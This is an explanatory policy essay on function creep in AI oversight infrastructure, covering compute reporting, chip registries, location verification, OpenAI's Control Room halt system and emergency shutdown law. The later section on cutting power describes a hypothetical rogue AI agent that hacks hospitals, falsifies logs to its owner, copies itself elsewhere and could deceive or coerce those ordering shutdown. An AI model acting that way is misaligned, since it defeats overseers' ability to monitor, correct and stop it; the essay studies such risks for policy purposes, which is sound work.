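# Function creep in AI oversight infrastructure built for emergencies

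## What function creep is and why it matters for AI monitoring

Function creep is the gradual expansion of a system's use to purposes, targets or users that people did not agree to when they accepted it. Scholars of privacy and surveillance use the term mostly for databases and other systems that process personal data. In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz gives the example of a company that installs a system to control who enters its grounds and later uses it to track attendance.

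The problem now arises for artificial intelligence because governments, researchers and AI companies want equipment that can detect or stop a dangerous AI system. Suppose a government requires every large data centre to report what runs on its chips and to install a mechanism that lets officials halt it. Ten years later the emergency has not come, but the mechanism, the reports, the staff who read them and the law that lets them do so are still in place. Police forces, tax inspectors and intelligence agencies could find some use for a record of who computes what. Would they get access to it, and what could stop them?

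Some equipment of this kind already exists. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job running a model in the company's research infrastructure and can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to intervene. OpenAI built it for its own research, but politicians want comparable powers for the state. Governor Gavin Newsom proposed in November 2026 that California should be able to shut down rogue AI agents in an emergency, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). Fadilpašić's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (2026) reports that members of the British House of Lords had called for a kill switch two months earlier.

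### Oversight infrastructure and standby capabilities

Oversight infrastructure is the hardware, software, reporting duties and legal powers that let someone outside an AI project see or stop what it does. Much of it concerns compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models, which developers measure in operations or chip-hours. An agency that knows who controls large amounts of compute can estimate who could train a powerful model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that compute monitoring also involves collecting information about what customers do with their computing resources.

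A standby capability is a monitoring or shutdown capability that someone has installed but intends to leave unused until an emergency. American law has a parallel in statutory powers that become available only when a president declares a national emergency. Healy's *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers* cites a Brennan Center for Justice count of more than 130 such powers, most of which require little more than a signature on the declaration.

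An order to shut down an AI system depends on a good deal of information. *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), notes that whoever issues the order may need to know where the incident comes from, how to halt it with the least disruption, and who controls the means to do so. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of physically locating an AI agent among five weaknesses that could defeat an order to cut its electricity. Parag Amin, a lawyer quoted by Newsweek, compared kill switches to the fire extinguishers that businesses have to keep. The comparison suits the switch better than the monitoring, because an extinguisher collects no information.

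A shutdown switch that works quickly needs a current record of what is running where, and somebody has to maintain that record even when there is no emergency. Function creep probably starts more easily with this monitoring than with the switch, because a record of who computes what has more everyday uses than the ability to shut down a data centre. Shutdown powers can still creep. Feldgoise and colleagues observe that an intervention at the same level can disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre. Officials who find that disconnecting a few chips is easy and causes little disruption may come to do it for small offences.

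Legislators have two standard ways to limit such powers. One is a sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants one for American emergency declarations. A declaration and the powers it triggers would lapse within about 20 days unless Congress authorised it, and Congress would have to approve every yearly renewal.

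Purpose limitation is a legal rule that forbids an organisation to collect data for one purpose and use them for another. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation contains a softer version, which allows further processing compatible with the original purpose. Kornweitz notes that it is not always clear what counts as compatible, and that police and intelligence agencies have mandates broad enough to override the rule on grounds of national security. The rule also has a more fundamental conflict with data-driven policing. According to *The principle of purpose limitation in data-driven policing*, it exists partly to limit the pooling and reuse of personal data, but pooling and reuse are a main reason police adopt data-driven methods.

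### Koops's definition

Bert-Jaap Koops, a professor of regulation and technology at Tilburg University, defined function creep in *The concept of function creep* (2021) as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". He found that hundreds of publications a year used the term to criticise developments in technology or data governance, but that none had examined the concept itself.

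The word "proper" in Koops's definition refers to what a system is for, which is narrower than what it can do. A teaching page on digital ethics, *function creep*, gives the example of a hammer, whose function is to hit nails. Someone could crush a skull with it, but most people would not call that its proper use. Somebody has to decide what a system is for, and with AI shutdown powers that decision may never have been made. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, criticize lawmakers for leaving unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. If a statute is vague on these points, nobody can later show that officials have departed from it.

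A change is transformative when it alters the proper activity in kind, and imperceptibly so when it happens in steps that each look like a little more of the same. Koops describes this as a change that looks linear but is non-linear. For example, an agency might use software to search data-centre logs for signs that a model is copying itself to other machines. Staff add a pattern for hacking tools, then one for bulk spam, then one for forged pictures of politicians. Each addition is one more line in a list. By the end, without anyone having formally proposed it, software that once searched for escaped AI systems is inspecting what people make with AI.

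An abstract of Koops's argument for Tilburg University's *TILT seminar* distinguishes creep from innovation by what people object to, which is both the change itself and the failure of those responsible to acknowledge that it requires discussion. Koops therefore treats the term as an accusation that calls for argument. A critic who uses it claims that a change is larger than it looks and demands a justification. The operator can reply that the new use falls within the old purpose, or admit that it is new and defend it. In Kornweitz's summary, Koops wants operators to assess their systems regularly, discuss the effects of possible creep and, where it has occurred, argue for the change or take measures to make it more acceptable. A new use can therefore be defensible even when the accusation of creep is correct.

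*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) reads Koops as describing expansion beyond a mandate "without an explicit decision", which makes the process hard to detect or control. Reuse can also be decided openly, as with Eurodac, the database of asylum seekers' fingerprints that the European Union set up to work out which member state should handle an application. In May 2012 the European Commission adopted a draft regulation that would let police consult Eurodac when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes. Critics could read the draft and object. The openness of the decision may have made little difference to the people in the database, because they had given their fingerprints under the earlier rules.

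An assessment of whether emergency AI monitoring would stay within its limits has to consider open decisions to reuse it as well as drift, because a parliament can vote to end a promise of single use. The two require different safeguards, since audits and publicity can expose drift but do little against a parliamentary majority that openly supports the new use.

Kornweitz disputes the idea that function creep is a deviation. The essay argues that designers build algorithmic systems so that others can repurpose them, that creep is how these systems normally operate, and that the belief that design can control use allows it to happen. Its main case is the World Food Programme, which keeps biometric data on people who receive food aid. When the Programme announced a partnership with the data-analytics firm Palantir to improve logistics, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government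 would suspect them of supplying information to American agencies. The Programme said that Palantir had no access to the personal data. The case is good evidence that a merely possible use can endanger people, which matters for any AI monitoring system that people could plausibly believe a hostile government shares. It does not show whether some systems creep less than others, which is what legislators need to know.

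### Four routes from emergency use to ordinary use

A safeguard can close one route to function creep and leave another open, so it helps to sort cases by route. The four routes below are a working division and do not come from Koops. The example for all four is a hypothetical law that requires cloud companies to tell an AI safety agency who rents enough chips to train a very powerful model.

- A new purpose. The agency begins to use the reports to find companies that have trained models on pirated films. The data, the companies and the staff are the same as before.
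- A wider set of targets. The agency still looks only for dangerous projects, but it now also demands reports on students who rent a handful of chips for a weekend.
- New users of the data. The immigration police obtain a login, and use it to find out which foreign researchers work at which laboratory.
- Unauthorised use. An analyst at the agency copies a company's rental records and sells them to a competitor. No rule has changed.

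Real proposals raise the same worries. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), on tracing AI agents in China, warns that an authority allowed to trace agents in serious criminal cases may start tracing them for administrative infractions, civil disputes and routine surveillance. Requiring legal process helps only while the list of acceptable legal grounds stays short. The paper treats this as a governance risk that no protocol can remove, and relies on institutions to make creep detectable and reversible. Unauthorised use is more of a security problem. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers chips that would check their own computations for malicious use of AI, and concludes that such a mechanism would be, at the very least, a government-mandated security vulnerability in all frontier AI hardware.

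Purpose limitation can restrict new purposes and, if carefully drafted, new users. It does not stop a reporting threshold from falling, and a dishonest analyst will ignore it. A sunset clause can end all lawful uses at once, but only on its expiry date, and the agency may keep the data it gathered before then.

### What would show that a safeguard worked

The existence of a legal safeguard is not evidence that it restrains anyone. Better evidence would be measured use before and after the safeguard took effect, or a documented attempt at reuse that it blocked. Suppose an agency searched its register 400 times in one year for reasons unrelated to AI safety, and 30 times in the year after a new law required a judge's approval. That drop would be a good sign, provided that staff had not simply relabelled their searches or switched to another database. A blocked attempt would be a case where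 the police asked for the register, a judge refused, and the police went without it. Such a refusal is informative because it shows that somebody wanted the data, whereas the strength of a safeguard that nobody has tried to get around is unknown. It does not show that the safeguard would survive a legislature that could rewrite the law.

Evidence of both kinds is scarce, partly because of a selection problem. Journalists, courts and scholars write about databases that police misused, but hardly ever about one that a ministry used only as intended for twenty years. The hundreds of publications a year that Koops mentions use the term as criticism, and there is no equally popular word for a system that is used only for its original purpose. If a reader knows of 20 monitoring systems that crept, the true rate could be 20 in 25 or 20 in 2,000, and studying those 20 would not show which.

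The record can also understate creep, because creep is by Koops's definition hard to notice and intelligence agencies do not publicize what they do with data. Some systems that appear to have kept to their original purpose must have been misused in ways that have not come to light. Outsiders cannot tell restraint from undiscovered misuse unless somebody independent can inspect a log of every use. A partial remedy is to choose cases by how they began, whatever became of them, for example by following all the powers that one statute created or every country's version of the same app.

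### Three positions

People who agree that creep is a danger still disagree about whether to build monitoring infrastructure before an emergency. Those who would build it can cite Colgan and colleagues, who found that American officials could not currently cut the power to an escaped AI system both quickly and lawfully. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out research questions on how to monitor compute in support of a halt to dangerous AI development. Others would not build at all. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of AI catastrophe threatens to make emergency powers normal before any emergency has occurred. A third group would build only what can serve a single purpose. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that engineers can design chip monitoring with protections against government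 misuse, and *Resistance Technologies* (2025) describes the same aim in privacy engineering, to provide the functions a system needs without enabling creep. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, however, the mechanisms best able to verify and enforce also provoke the strongest political objections, and better engineering alone cannot resolve this conflict.

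## The monitoring systems proposed for AI and what each can see

Seven kinds of system recur in plans for overseeing AI. The table below lists the data each one collects, who holds the data, a hypothetical example of an ordinary investigation that could use the data, and what would have to change first. The readiness ratings come from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which sorts 20 mechanisms into four tiers. A mechanism is currently deployable if a production system or working prototype exists, and near-term if it needs engineering but no fundamental research. It requires R&D if no working prototype exists, and is speculative if it is only a concept. The ratings do not cover the last two rows, which describe systems that AI companies run themselves.

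| System | Data | Holder | Ordinary investigation | What that use would take | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know-your-customer checks: cloud providers verify and record who rents their computing power | Names, owners, key staff, stated purpose, chip-hours | Cloud provider | Tax evasion, hidden company ownership | A court order for one customer, a new law for routine access to all | Near-term (billing records exist already) |
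| Reports of large training runs | Who trained a model, and with how much compute | Government agency | Copyright or competition cases | A law or rule that lets the agency share its reports | Currently deployable |
| Chip registry | Identifier, owner and site of each advanced chip | Government agency | Theft, customs fraud | A law or rule on sharing | Near-term |
| Location verification: a chip proves roughly where it is | Chip identifier, time of each check, distance from a known server | Chip maker or server operator, possibly an agency | Stolen chips, assets hidden from creditors | A software update to start the checks, then a rule on sharing | Near-term in software, R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
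| Attestation and workload records: a chip signs statements about its own state or the software it runs | Operations performed, software version, fingerprints of training data | Chip owner, who passes statements to a regulator | Training on pirated material | New hardware for records that an owner cannot falsify | Mostly requires R&D |
| Monitoring of a model's users | Account details, prompts, answers, safety flags | AI company | Almost any crime that a suspect discussed with a chatbot | A court order for one account, a software update to search all accounts for a new topic | In use |
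| Central halt system | Running jobs, stop orders | AI company | Leaks, misconduct by staff | A decision by the company | In use at OpenAI |

### Cloud records and customer checks

Cloud providers already hold much of the data a regulator of compute would want. To bill customers and detect fraud, they record which chips a customer uses, for how many hours, how the chips connect to one another and how much power they draw. An official could often infer from these records that a customer is training a large model, without seeing the customer's code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software using such signals identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who try to disguise their work.

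Even if customers are honest, software with 95% accuracy would bring a lot of unrelated work to an investigator's attention. If a provider runs a million jobs a year, of which 10,000 are AI training, and the software misclassifies 5% of each group, it would flag 9,500 training jobs correctly and 49,500 other jobs wrongly. About five in six flags would point to work that doesn't interest the regulator, such as climate simulations or financial models.

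A know-your-customer check, like the one banks do when they open an account, attaches names to these records. Egan and Heim, whose proposal the taxonomy describes, want to keep the check narrow. Providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a reporting threshold, without opening the customer's data or code. But a customer can split a job among several providers, each of which sees only a small part. To catch this, somebody has to pool the providers' records, including those of many customers well below the threshold. The pooled register would be much more useful to the police than any one company's records, and the people who build it would have a good safety reason to do so.

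In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large AI models. The Commerce Department published a draft rule to implement this in January 2024, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes from the order that reporting by cloud providers is operationally feasible. Because no provider ever had to file a report under a final rule, that conclusion seems too strong, and the episode is no evidence either way about function creep.

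A narrower version returned through export control in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the Commerce Department reviews licences to sell certain chips to China. According to a summary of the rule, *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must give the agency lists of intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and must verify that know-your-customer checks are in place. The American government therefore receives customer lists as a condition of chip sales, without any AI safety law.

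### Chip registries and location verification

A chip registry gives every advanced chip an identifier and tracks it from the factory to its destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. This is manageable because few plants make the most advanced types of chips, with fewer than two dozen doing so worldwide in 2023.

Location verification would keep the registry up to date. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, and using several servers can narrow the area. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already contains security features that could support the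 method. The check does not show what the chip is computing.

As of 4 December 2026 no American law required such checks, but Congress was close to passing one. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters of AI chips to use some method of detecting whether the chips have been smuggled. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. In the committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the chairman said the aim was to keep chips from the Chinese military. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the act would cost $12 million through 2031 if Congress provides the money.

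Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) named it as one of three chip bills being considered for inclusion. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that Scott's approval had been the last one needed and that leaders expected to release the package within days.

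The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, disputes that the technology is ready. In March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the opposite. He told reporters that they never put this in writing, so the claim depends on his recollection.

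The text of the bill has changed. Huizenga (2026) offered a detailed version in the House in June, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and require anyone involved in designing, selling or guarding the chips to supply the information. To detect smuggling, the department could choose among on-site audits, signed declarations by a trusted company, location checks by server and other methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reads the committee's version the same way. The department could therefore build a worldwide register of chips and their users without using server location checks.

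Huizenga's text says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, to require physical changes to hardware for location checks, or to cover chips inside the United States. This is weaker than a prohibition. It means that the bill does not order these things, and leaves open whether the department could do them under some other power. Several other provisions leave room for growth:

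- The destinations of concern are the countries under an American arms embargo and "any other country determined by the Secretary".
- Yearly reviews of possible improvements must examine ways to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, which is a wider aim than stopping smugglers.
- The reviews must also count better inventory management by companies as a possible benefit, so a commercial second use is already in the draft.

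The text carries over existing rules on the confidentiality of export-control information, but sets no date for deleting the record.

### Records made on the chip

A regulator needs a record from the chip itself to learn what it computed without going through the cloud provider. The usual proposal is attestation, in which the manufacturer burns a secret key into the chip, the chip signs a statement with that key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the statement is genuine. A developer could then prove that a training run stayed below a legal limit, or that a particular safety test took place, without handing over the model.

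Parts of this already exist in the H100 chip, which has counters that track its operations, memory use and network traffic, and a protected area that can sign statements. But engineers built the counters for debugging, and an owner who controls the chip's built-in software may be able to manipulate them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that the protected area did not yet work for jobs spread over many chips, and the largest training runs use thousands.

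Designs for more reliable records add a second processor, housed in a tamper-proof enclosure, that monitors everything entering or leaving the AI chip. It could record how much compute a run used, which data went into it and the conditions under which the finished model runs. The taxonomy cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the feature. If chip companies had begun when the taxonomy appeared in April 2026, wide coverage would come between late 2031 and 2034.

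The record of training data could also help identify pirated or illegal files. It would consist of hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from files. A film studio that suspected a developer of training on pirated copies could calculate the hashes of its own films and ask a court to compare them with the record. The comparison would fail if the developer had first converted the files to another format, because even a small change to a file produces a different hash. The studio would still have a reason to ask, as would a prosecutor looking for illegal images.

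*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, the report of a 2024 workshop, treats this sort of flexibility as an advantage. Because new hardware takes years to reach the market, the report calls for researchers to prepare tools now that governments can decide to use or ignore later. It accepts that nobody can foresee all the policy uses. It suggests that chip makers could also enforce their own terms of service, for example by detecting customers who link cheap gaming chips to train AI. But it warns that careless designs could let governments increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. The argument for flexibility and the warning both seem right, though they conflict. If the manufacturer can update the second processor remotely, a government could change what millions of chips report without replacing any of them. Privacy-preserving versions try to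 limit this by restricting what the processor can disclose.

### Users and their conversations

Compute records show the size of a job. A company that offers a chatbot also has the text of what people ask it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists monitoring among the company's safeguards from training to deployment, and includes protection against misuse at scale once outsiders have access to a model. A company does not know beforehand which user is trying to make a nerve agent, so to find that person it has to run some kind of check on everyone's conversations.

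This makes conversations the most useful of these records for ordinary policing. A list of chip-hours doesn't help a detective investigating a burglary, but the suspect may have asked a chatbot how to open a particular lock or how to explain where they were that night. If the company still has the text, the detective needs only a court order, not a new law or new equipment. How long the company keeps conversations that raised no safety concern therefore matters a great deal, because a company that deletes them after a month has little to give a detective who asks after two.

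Searching everyone's conversations for a new topic, such as tax shelters or a planned demonstration, would require little new engineering, though it would be a larger legal step. Companies can search only their own users' conversations, so they would miss anyone who downloads a model and runs it on a private computer. Terrorists who take that precaution would be harder to detect than burglars who don't.

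### Halt systems inside companies

OpenAI's Control Room, which covers the company's research jobs, is the clearest working example of a halt system. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how it works. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a problem, it can raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running that model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses. This can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking afresh at every request.

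If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the system works again. This prevents people from getting around the switch by disabling Control Room. It also makes Control Room only partly a standby capability, because OpenAI's own research stops whenever the system does.

Staff are the most exposed to second uses. Management could check the system's list of jobs after a leak to see which had been running, or search it for employees who use company chips for private projects. The company could decide to do either on its own, provided it keeps the old entries. Customers are in a different position because OpenAI has separate shutdown tools for its public services, according to 凤凰网. A government that wanted to give stop orders itself would need a law, such as the emergency shutdown bills that several politicians have proposed.

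### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

American export rules stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but for years the rules let them rent the same chips in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its rules. The bureau repeated that view in 2014.

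The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed this exception on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions. It took effect at once, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

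A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit is roughly 760 of these chips.

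Complying with the rule doesn't require installing anything, but the operator of a Malaysian data centre now has to find out who owns each large tenant, directly or through other companies. The operator also has to keep checking, because the rule applies when a chip's use changes after the sale. It may have to add up usage across linked sites too. An exemption for recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, probably adds to what the operator must learn, because a tenant who wants the exemption has to show what its computations are for.

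The bureau calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". That fairly describes its purpose, since a ban on buying chips achieves little if the buyer can rent them elsewhere. In Koops's terms, though, the change may be larger than it looks, because a regime that began with hardware shipments now covers the continuing relationship between a data centre and its customers. The case is an example of widening the set of targets, and the bureau made the change openly. It shows how much a government can add to what it sees by changing a legal interpretation, but it is not evidence that emergency systems creep, because the change had nothing to do with an AI emergency.

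### What happens when a threshold falls

A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a reporting or monitoring duty applies. Executive Order 14110 set one at 10²⁶ operations for a single model. Assume that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The run then takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

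That is 100,000 chips for 29 days. Each time the threshold falls by a factor of ten, so does the number of chips. The last column below assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Threshold (operations) | Chip-hours | Chips for 29 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 69 million | 100,000 | $139 million |
| 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | 10,000 | $14 million |
| 10²⁴ | 690,000 | 1,000 | $1.4 million |
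| 10²³ | 69,000 | 100 | $139,000 |
| 10²² | 6,900 | 10 | $14,000 |

Lowering the reporting threshold from 10²⁶ operations to 10²³ would extend the duty to report from a handful of large companies to university groups, start-ups, hospitals that train models on their own scans, and companies that want to keep their work secret. BLOOM, an open language model that an international group of researchers released in 2022, took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, or about 580 chips for 29 days on the same assumptions. Its makers would not have had to report it under the American threshold. Under a threshold of 10²³, a government would have had their names, their provider and the dates of the run, though the cloud provider's equipment and billing records would have been the same in either case.

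Regulators have safety reasons to lower the compute threshold. Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less compute, so an agency that wants to keep track of equally capable models has to keep lowering the threshold. Customers can also avoid detection by splitting their runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a calculation that someone could in theory hide a run the size of BLOOM's as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations. To see each of those jobs, a regulator would have to set the threshold at 10²², which would cover anyone with $14,000 to spend on chips. The paper also cites research that models far below current thresholds can be dangerous, and that simply lowering the limits to catch them would disrupt a lot of harmless academic and business work.

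The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Some researchers want to raise this threshold to 10²⁶ because the compute used for the largest models has grown so fast. If the threshold stays fixed, the rule will cover more organisations as chips improve. With chips four times as fast, a 29-day training run that needed 100,000 chips would need only 25,000, so more organisations could afford a run that they have to report. The European Commission can amend the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the member states can block but do not have to pass.

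## The case for building monitoring before an emergency

Several of these systems would take years to install, so supporters argue for building them before an emergency. If a government gets a week's warning of a dangerous AI system, it can use only the monitoring it already has.

### Warning time and building time

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument about technology in general in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and asks what would happen if we drew a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an imaginary world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not keep the discovery secret for long or confiscate all the glass. Eventually some people would use the bomb, whether for ransom or just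 to see what happened.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless states become far better at preventing crimes and at cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

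Bostrom concludes that a surveillance system would have to exist before a specific danger appeared, though the state could leave most of its capacity unused until then. Suppose a biology laboratory publishes a paper, and a week later a blogger explains how anybody could use the result for mass killing. The authorities might have only days or hours to find everyone who tries it. A system capable of that would take many years to build, and politicians would need further time to agree on it.

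Bostrom concedes that a system on standby carries some of the dangers of one in use. He quotes a critic, Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in people's homes that the police may activate only with a warrant. Even if officials obeyed that rule for many years, a later government could ignore it and use the cameras. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building it is risky "even if one does not intend for the key to be turned".

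He has three replies. Designers could add safeguards, such as requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates, though he leaves open how likely this is to work. A careful project in quiet times might also pre-empt a worse one that a government would rush through during a crisis. And even if the project made totalitarianism more likely on balance, the protection might be worth the risk.

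The argument for building monitoring before an emergency depends on what frightened people will accept. Bostrom imagines a world where bombs that can destroy cities are easy to make. He expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A surveillance system designed in that mood would probably have few protections. This is a conjecture about an imaginary case, and the history of emergency laws is the closest thing we have to a test of it.

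The paper is less clear about ordinary policing. Its argument supports only the ability to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, so it gives no reason to let tax inspectors use the system. But Bostrom also counts a second use as a benefit, suggesting that universal surveillance would probably save money even without any catastrophe to prevent, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime. A finance ministry that had paid for such a system and left it unused for ten years would find the same benefit attractive, which makes it hard to keep the system on standby as promised. Bostrom doesn't say whether the arguments for surveillance outweigh those against.

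The strength of the argument depends on how likely a black ball is. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes a rough opposite of that hypothesis. His Friendly World Hypothesis holds that it is extremely unlikely that any technology will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even with policing as limited as it is now. He thinks many disputes about catastrophic risk depend on which hypothesis people believe. Someone who is confident that the world is friendly has little reason to pay for standby surveillance. Nielsen implicitly believed this for most of his life and now has doubts, but he wants any new arrangement to keep most of the benefits of liberal institutions.

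### Chips and rules that take years

For AI, the lead-time argument is strongest for hardware. If a government ordered work on a second, tamper-proof processor on the day of an emergency, wide coverage would take an estimated five and a half to eight years. Nobody has a practical way to add one to the millions of chips already running in data centres.

Even an early start leaves some AI chips without the feature. If the world's stock doubled every year and all new chips had the feature, the older ones would still make up a sixteenth of the total after four years. These older chips matter because running a finished model takes far less compute than training it.

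Some of the proposed hardware could enforce rules as well as record what happens. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence, so an authority could stop it by declining to renew the licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a benefit of location checks outside emergencies. If chips could reliably prove where they were, the United States might not need to extend its export restrictions to third countries through which smugglers operate. This is a reasonable argument for installing location checks early, but it requires governments to use them every day, so it cannot support a system meant to stay on standby.

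Writing the rules can be slow too. The Commerce Department still had no final rule on customer checks fifteen months after President Biden called for one. A frightened Congress would presumably move faster, but it would be very unlikely to act within the hours or days of Bostrom's example.

### The difficulty of cutting the power

The most concrete evidence that the United States is unprepared comes from Colgan and colleagues, political scientists at Brown University and elsewhere, who found that officials could not lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system fast enough. The researchers reason that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. The law matters more in a less severe case, where a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware and its developer cannot or will not stop it.

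Their example is an AI agent that a mid-sized company adapts for commercial hacking and runs on rented space in a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives its owner false logs. The developer of the underlying model has no control over the adapted version or the machines it runs on.

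The authors treat cutting the power as the last of six responses because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Response | Who would carry it out | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | Developer, or company running the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnecting it from the network and cancelling its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It holds accounts that no human knows about |
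| Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on other people's machines |
| Shutting down the data centre | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| Forcing network companies to cut it off | Internet carriers and exchanges | A single missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| Cutting grid electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

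The first five responses could all fail together, because a capable system might deceive or coerce the people who would order them.

Difficulty finding the hardware is one of five ways the power cut could fail, according to Colgan and colleagues. Others include on-site backup power and uncertainty over the law and over which institutions would act. Backup power kept data centres running in two recent events that severed their grid connections. Some new sites may not use the grid at all, which would leave a utility nothing to disconnect. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes two gas-powered, off-grid data centres, of 7.6 and about 2 gigawatts, that Amazon and Microsoft are developing in West Texas.

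The rules for the grid make no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. A court could eventually order it, but Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) points out that a rogue AI agent might copy itself elsewhere in the meantime. Powerful systems also run across many machines at once, so there may be no single plug to pull, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it. Colgan and colleagues accept that the grid is a weak backstop at best, and that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

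Emergency planning could fix much of this without any record of what customers compute. Congress could name the official who may order a disconnection and set a deadline for a judge to review it. Utilities could rehearse the procedure with data-centre operators, and each site could file a plan of its generators. Finding the hardware does require some record of which systems run where, so that part of the problem supports monitoring.

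Two American politicians, Lieu and Moran, want to give the Department of Homeland Security the authority to order a company to shut down an AI model when control is lost, according to DW. Colgan and colleagues consider current proposals insufficient because they focus on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

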